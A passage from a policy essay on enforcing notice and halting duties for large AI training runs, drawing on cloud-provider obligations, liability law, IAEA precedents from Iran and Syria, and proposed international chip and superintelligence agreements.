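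The provider would then have to watch the 30,000 chips, because the developer could move the training there and add another 10^25 FLOP in about ten days. Heim and colleagues say that providers can't yet block a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. The provider could instead limit traffic between machines, as Scher and Thiergart suggest for paused clusters, and leave the hospitals' service mostly intact.

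An order to halt a training run should require the cloud provider to suspend the job rather than close the account in the usual way, since closing an account can eventually delete the customer's stored data, including the logs and checkpoints the regulator needs. If the developer rented through a reseller, cutting off the reseller would harm all its other customers, so cloud contracts should let the company that runs the chips stop a single job, even when a reseller sold the computing time.

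### Privacy and cost

Customers have good reason to worry about who gets their information. A developer's computing orders reveal when its next model may appear, and a government that can demand this information may use it for other purposes. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Foreign customers might prefer a provider in another country, and the developers with the most to hide would be the most likely to leave.

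The duties described here require much less information than that. They concern a few large companies, whereas Europe's data protection law mainly protects individuals. Routine reports would need only a receipt number, a count of chips and dates. Officials should need a court order or the customer's consent to examine code or data.

The banking comparison also raises concerns about cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. They expect the burden on cloud providers to be low, because banks have to monitor millions of customers while only a handful of cloud customers can afford a frontier run. That is plausible if the duties begin at a high threshold. The 2024 Commerce proposal would have made providers identify every foreign customer, however small. Heim and colleagues report criticism that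 this would harm privacy and competitiveness without doing much to prevent cyberattacks.

Smaller providers would find even narrow duties harder to meet than Amazon or Microsoft would, and some might stop hosting large jobs. The regulator could reduce this problem by running the receipt system itself and supplying free software for the usage reports.

Heavy penalties could also make providers report every odd-looking job to protect themselves. American banks and other financial companies file more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year, far more than investigators can follow up. Automatic reports based on a job's size would mean providers had to judge less often whether a job looks suspicious.

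### Protecting providers that obey

A provider that obeys an order to cut off a developer may be breaking a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If the order later proves invalid, the developer could sue the provider for the lost time. Without protection from liability, a careful provider would ask its lawyers to review the order or wait for a court to confirm it while the training run continued.

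American law already protects companies in similar positions. The Defense Production Act shields them from liability for damages caused by complying with orders under the act. Banks that report suspicious activity are protected from lawsuits by the customers they report. If a law enforcement agency asks a bank in writing to keep a suspicious account open, the bank is also protected from penalties for doing so. An AI regulator might want a similar power to let a suspicious run continue for a few hours while it traced copies of the weights.

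A statute on training runs should protect from liability any provider that follows a written order or sends an honest report, even if the regulator turns out to be wrong. A developer with a claim over a mistaken halt should bring it against the government. The protection shouldn't cover a provider that carelessly deletes the checkpoints or goes beyond the order, for example by shutting down services the order didn't mention.

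If a developer could stop paying rent during a halt, a provider renting it 100,000 chips would lose $6 million a day by complying with the halt, unless it found another customer. The law should require a developer that failed to give notice to keep paying rent, minus whatever the provider earns by renting the chips to someone else.

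## Runs in other countries and breaches by states

Enforcement is simplest when the developer, its managers and the chips are all in one country, but often they aren't. An American company may train a model in the Gulf, or a foreign company may rent chips in Virginia. A government may also train a model in secret, or protect a company that does.

### What national law can reach

International law generally lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its citizens and companies do abroad, but its officials may not enter another country to enforce those rules without that country's consent.

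| Case | Whom the government can reach | What it can do | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A domestic company trains abroad | The company and its managers | Order them to stop, and punish them | The building and the chips |
| A foreign company rents domestic chips | The compute provider | Have the job suspended and the stored data preserved | The developer's managers, and weights already sent home |
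| A state hides or protects a run | Nobody involved in the run | Use diplomacy, sanctions and export controls | The run itself |

If an American developer trained on 100,000 chips in the Gulf, a US regulator could order the company to stop, and its engineers in California could probably do so remotely. But Congress would have to give the regulator that power explicitly. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless it clearly indicates otherwise. The statute should also cover foreign subsidiaries, since the law usually treats a company as belonging to the country where it is registered. American sanctions on Iran already bind foreign subsidiaries that US companies own or control. The host country could still forbid compliance with the order, as the EU has forbidden European companies to comply with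 certain American sanctions since 1996.

When a foreign company rents domestic chips, the government can order the compute provider to suspend the job. Fining a customer with no assets or sales in the country is harder, which is another reason to make the provider check for a notice. The regulator also has to stop the weights from leaving the country. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send a trillion-weight model abroad in 27 minutes, so a halting order should require the provider to block large outgoing transfers before the customer learns of the order.

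National law is of little use against a state that hides or protects a run, because governments are generally immune from other countries' courts for their official acts. States would have to owe each other a duty of notice, as they do under the rules on nuclear power.

### Iran and the timing of notice

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. These states must also send the agency design information about new facilities. Iran's safeguards agreement requires this "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, and Code 3.1 of a supplementary document sets the deadline.

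The original rule required the information at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors made the deadline earlier, to when a state decides to build the facility or authorises construction. Iran accepted the new rule in 2003, then announced in March 2007 that it was going back to the old one. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) explains that Iran couldn't do this alone, because any change needed the agreement of both sides.

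The difference mattered in September 2009, when Iran told the agency that it was building a uranium enrichment plant at Fordow. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), inspectors who visited the following month found construction well advanced, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges but none yet installed. Iran said work had begun in the second half of 2007 and the plant would open in 2011. Iran's notice was therefore about two years late under the new rule. It was early under the old rule if uranium was due to arrive at the start of 2011, because the deadline would then have fallen in July 2010.

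The late notice left the agency less time to plan inspections and made it less confident that Iran had no other hidden sites. Similarly, a regulator may have a year or more to prepare if it hears about a data centre when construction is approved, but only days if it first hears when a run is about to start. However, data centres have many uses besides training, so early notice of the building wouldn't reveal much about any particular run. A treaty could require two notices, one when a state approves a very large data centre and another before each run. The newer nuclear rule also works in stages, requiring states to send more information as the design develops.

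A deadline that depends on a decision is also hard to enforce, because outsiders can rarely prove when somebody decided something. The IAEA had satellite images showing construction at Fordow from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments said design work had started in 2006. To test Iran's account, the agency had to ask for the original drawings and access to the plant's designers. Delivering or reserving chips leaves better records than a decision, so a deadline tied to either would work better.

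It was also unclear how serious the breach was. The IAEA's legal adviser said Iran had failed to meet its obligations under the supplementary document, but found it hard to conclude that following the old rule breached the safeguards agreement itself. The agreement's wording was broad, and for 22 years the agency had accepted that the old rule satisfied it. A treaty on training runs could avoid this problem by putting the deadline in its main text.

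According to the United Nations (2011), the Security Council decided in 2010 that Iran must apply the newer rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* explains that the requirements in the Council's earlier resolutions ended when the 2015 nuclear deal took effect in January 2016. In February 2021, Iran again stopped applying the rule. Of the states with significant nuclear activities and a full safeguards agreement, Iran was still the only one not applying it in June 2026, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

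### Syria, and how long a finding can take

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The following April, the United States gave the IAEA evidence that it had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor. By the time inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium, but Syria said the old building had been an ordinary military one and refused further access. In May 2011 the agency concluded the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. In June the agency's Board found Syria in non-compliance, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions, for building a reactor in secret and failing to provide its design. It referred the case to the Security Council, which took no action because Russia and China were opposed.

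The Board was therefore willing to treat a missing notice as non-compliance without certainty. But the decision took almost four years, and the reactor was gone before the investigation started. A finished training run might leave even less evidence than a demolished reactor, because a state can erase logs and put the weights on a portable drive. A treaty on training runs should let inspectors count a refusal of access against the state, since otherwise a state that destroys evidence does better than one that cooperates.

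Some of the delay comes from the procedure. Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defining Noncompliance*. The Board then has to consider how much assurance the existing inspections provide and give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer more. According to the IAEA's legal adviser, a finding of non-compliance doesn't oblige the Board to take any particular action. In 2009 an international commission criticised a delay of nearly three years in Iran's case, though an Arms Control Association article calls the criticism unwarranted. In three years, a cluster of 100,000 chips could complete 37 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, one after another.

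A treaty on training runs should therefore separate the decision to halt a run from the decision about whether anyone broke the rules, as a domestic law should. The state would have to pause a suspected run within a day or so of a request from inspectors, but there would be no deadline for deciding whether the state had broken the treaty.

Iran's recent history shows how badly military force can work as a last resort. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States did so on 22 June. The agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors by the end of the month. After further attacks in February 2026, it had access to only one of Iran's declared sites, the Bushehr power plant. It could no longer say where Iran's enriched uranium was, including an estimated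 441 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Bombing a data centre could have a similar result. It would destroy the chips but not copies of the weights stored elsewhere, and it would probably end the inspections that might have found those copies.

### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would set standards for frontier training, monitor whether companies and data centres followed them, and help more countries benefit from AI. Its members would already have domestic rules on frontier training, which the agency would align. It would start by comparing published documents and might eventually inspect data centres. The IAEA also took time to develop inspections, agreeing its model for them only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

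A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give states a reason to comply. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency hadn't found compliant. The NPT restricts nuclear exports in a similar way. A state could regain access to chips by complying. Belfield would start with a registry that gave each advanced chip a unique identity, then add records of who was responsible for each chip, and random audits.

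This is more plausible for chips than for most goods because their supply is so concentrated. According to Belfield, each sensitive item that nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an advanced chip depend on one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a few governments could operate the agreement. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections under a separate arrangement that could serve as a model.

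If the certification standard included a duty of notice, the United States would now fail it. The country imports most of its advanced chips from Taiwan, but the other members could hardly cut off the country that designs them. They would have to either exempt the United States, which would make the scheme look even more unfair to excluded states, or leave notice out of the standard.

The agreement should also distinguish between a breach by a company and one by its government. If a single company in a certified country misses a notice, other members should not deny chips to every hospital and university there. The government has done its duty if it halts the run, tells the agency and penalises the company according to its fault. If it refuses to investigate, or turns out to have helped the company, the state is itself in breach, and other members have reason to restrict its supply of chips.

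### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a far stricter approach, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs, possibly for decades. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction.

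| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No notice or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ban would begin at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for notice. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. States would have 120 days to register these clusters and would update the list every 90 days.

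The clause closest to Belfield's proposal requires a state that discovers a run above the thresholds to report it to the coalition's technical body and halt it. The run can resume only with that body's approval. The state has no discretion and doesn't need to show that the run is dangerous. This clause could work equally well in a treaty that required only notice, because it makes halting a company's undeclared run a duty that governments owe each other.

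The draft deals less well with fault. It presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. Another article lets states respond to such attempts with "Protective Actions", which include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. These must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies, states must first try sanctions and other peaceful measures. Even so, a laboratory that miscounted its compute would initially fall into the same legal category as a government secretly trying to build superintelligence. The presumption should at least lapse when the state halts the run and opens its records.

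A state that suspected another of cheating could ask for an explanation, due within five days, or request a challenge inspection, which would require the other state to open the site within 24 hours of approval. These deadlines are short for diplomacy, but at the speed assumed earlier, a cluster of 100,000 chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in seven hours and reach 17 times that in five days. The draft relies on permanent monitoring to prevent this at declared sites. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would take about 29 days to reach the limit, which would leave time for an inspection if someone knew where the cluster was.

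Challenge inspections would also need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues partly make up for the veto by having each country independently verify the other's compliance using its own intelligence services.

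States might also hesitate to reveal where their chips are, because a government that expects an attack will see a register of its data centres as a list of targets. Iran said it built Fordow because of threats to bomb its main enrichment plant, and Scher and colleagues say one advantage of concentrating chips is that they are easier to disable.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement they propose doesn't exist. They suggest building up to the agreement in stages, starting with transparency between governments.

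### Would denying chips deter a state?

The threat of withholding chips would put much more pressure on some states than on others. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that lacked effective frontier rules in 2024. Both depend on foreign chips and would lose a lot if they were cut off. China was already largely cut off from the most advanced chips when Belfield wrote, so the threat would add little pressure there, though an offer to restore access might have some effect.

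A state also keeps the chips it already has. If China's estimated 1.1 million frontier chips matched those in the earlier examples, a tenth of them could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 26 days. A model doesn't have to be the best in the world to be dangerous, so these chips would still matter if the state fell behind. Belfield makes a good argument that it would, because chips go out of date within years or even months and a state without new ones can't compete at the frontier.

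More efficient training makes this problem worse. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then after two years a state with the same chips could get as much from a run of 10^26 FLOP as from one of 9 × 10^26 FLOP today. If leading developers also quadrupled their compute each year, the state would fall another 16-fold behind them in compute in those two years, but its own models would keep improving. Denying chips therefore delays a dangerous model but does not rule it out. For this reason, the 2025 draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which is much more intrusive than a duty of notice.

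Smugglers could supply a three-month run of 10^26 FLOP by diverting 30,000 chips, only one in every 670 of the world's frontier chips. Belfield reported in 2024 that most assessments found smuggling to be relatively small, and that China was years if not decades from making equivalent chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues described an emerging Chinese supply chain that already produced some notable AI chips. Threatening to deny a state chips also gives it more reason to smuggle them or learn to make them.

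A state that can't import chips may still rent them abroad. The 2025 draft would allow this at first, because the chips would stay under the coalition's monitoring, but would let members ban it later.

Chip denial is therefore a useful sanction against a state that wants to make money by hosting other countries' developers. It is much weaker against a large state determined to train its own models, though it could still limit the number and size of those models.

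### Do halts send runs abroad?

Belfield argues that governments wouldn't tolerate a "compute haven", the equivalent of a tax haven, and asks why chip-producing states would supply one. This is a reply to the common objection that developers will avoid national rules by training elsewhere. Few places could host the largest runs anyway. On the trends Belfield describes, a frontier run in 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses.

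The reply is convincing for runs of that size but not for those just above today's legal thresholds, because many countries could supply the 30 megawatts that a three-month run of 10^26 FLOP needs. A better answer is that moving the chips doesn't free a company from its home country's law if that law covers training abroad. To escape that law, the company would also have to move its headquarters and many of its staff, which is a lot of trouble just to avoid giving notice. The objection is stronger under stricter rules, because a company might think the move worthwhile to escape a ban or repeated halts of several months.

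Developers abroad can also catch up while those at home are paused. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is a serious argument against a national moratorium but a weak one against a three-day pause for one company that failed to give notice, because its domestic competitors would keep training.

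### Britain's proposed compact

The most recent government initiative is the "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for on 30 November 2026. Britain hopes to agree the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

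The announcement doesn't mention advance notice of training, halts or sanctions. A duty of notice would fit most naturally under the guardrail on openness. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. If Britain proposed such a duty, it would be asking other countries for something it doesn't require at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight.

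The G20 includes the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, so it could bring together the main AI powers and a country that might host foreign developers' runs. It doesn't include Taiwan, and its declarations aren't legally binding. A G20 compact could still commit governments to tell each other about frontier runs on their territory and to halt any undeclared ones they discover. Each government would need a domestic law giving it the power to do so.
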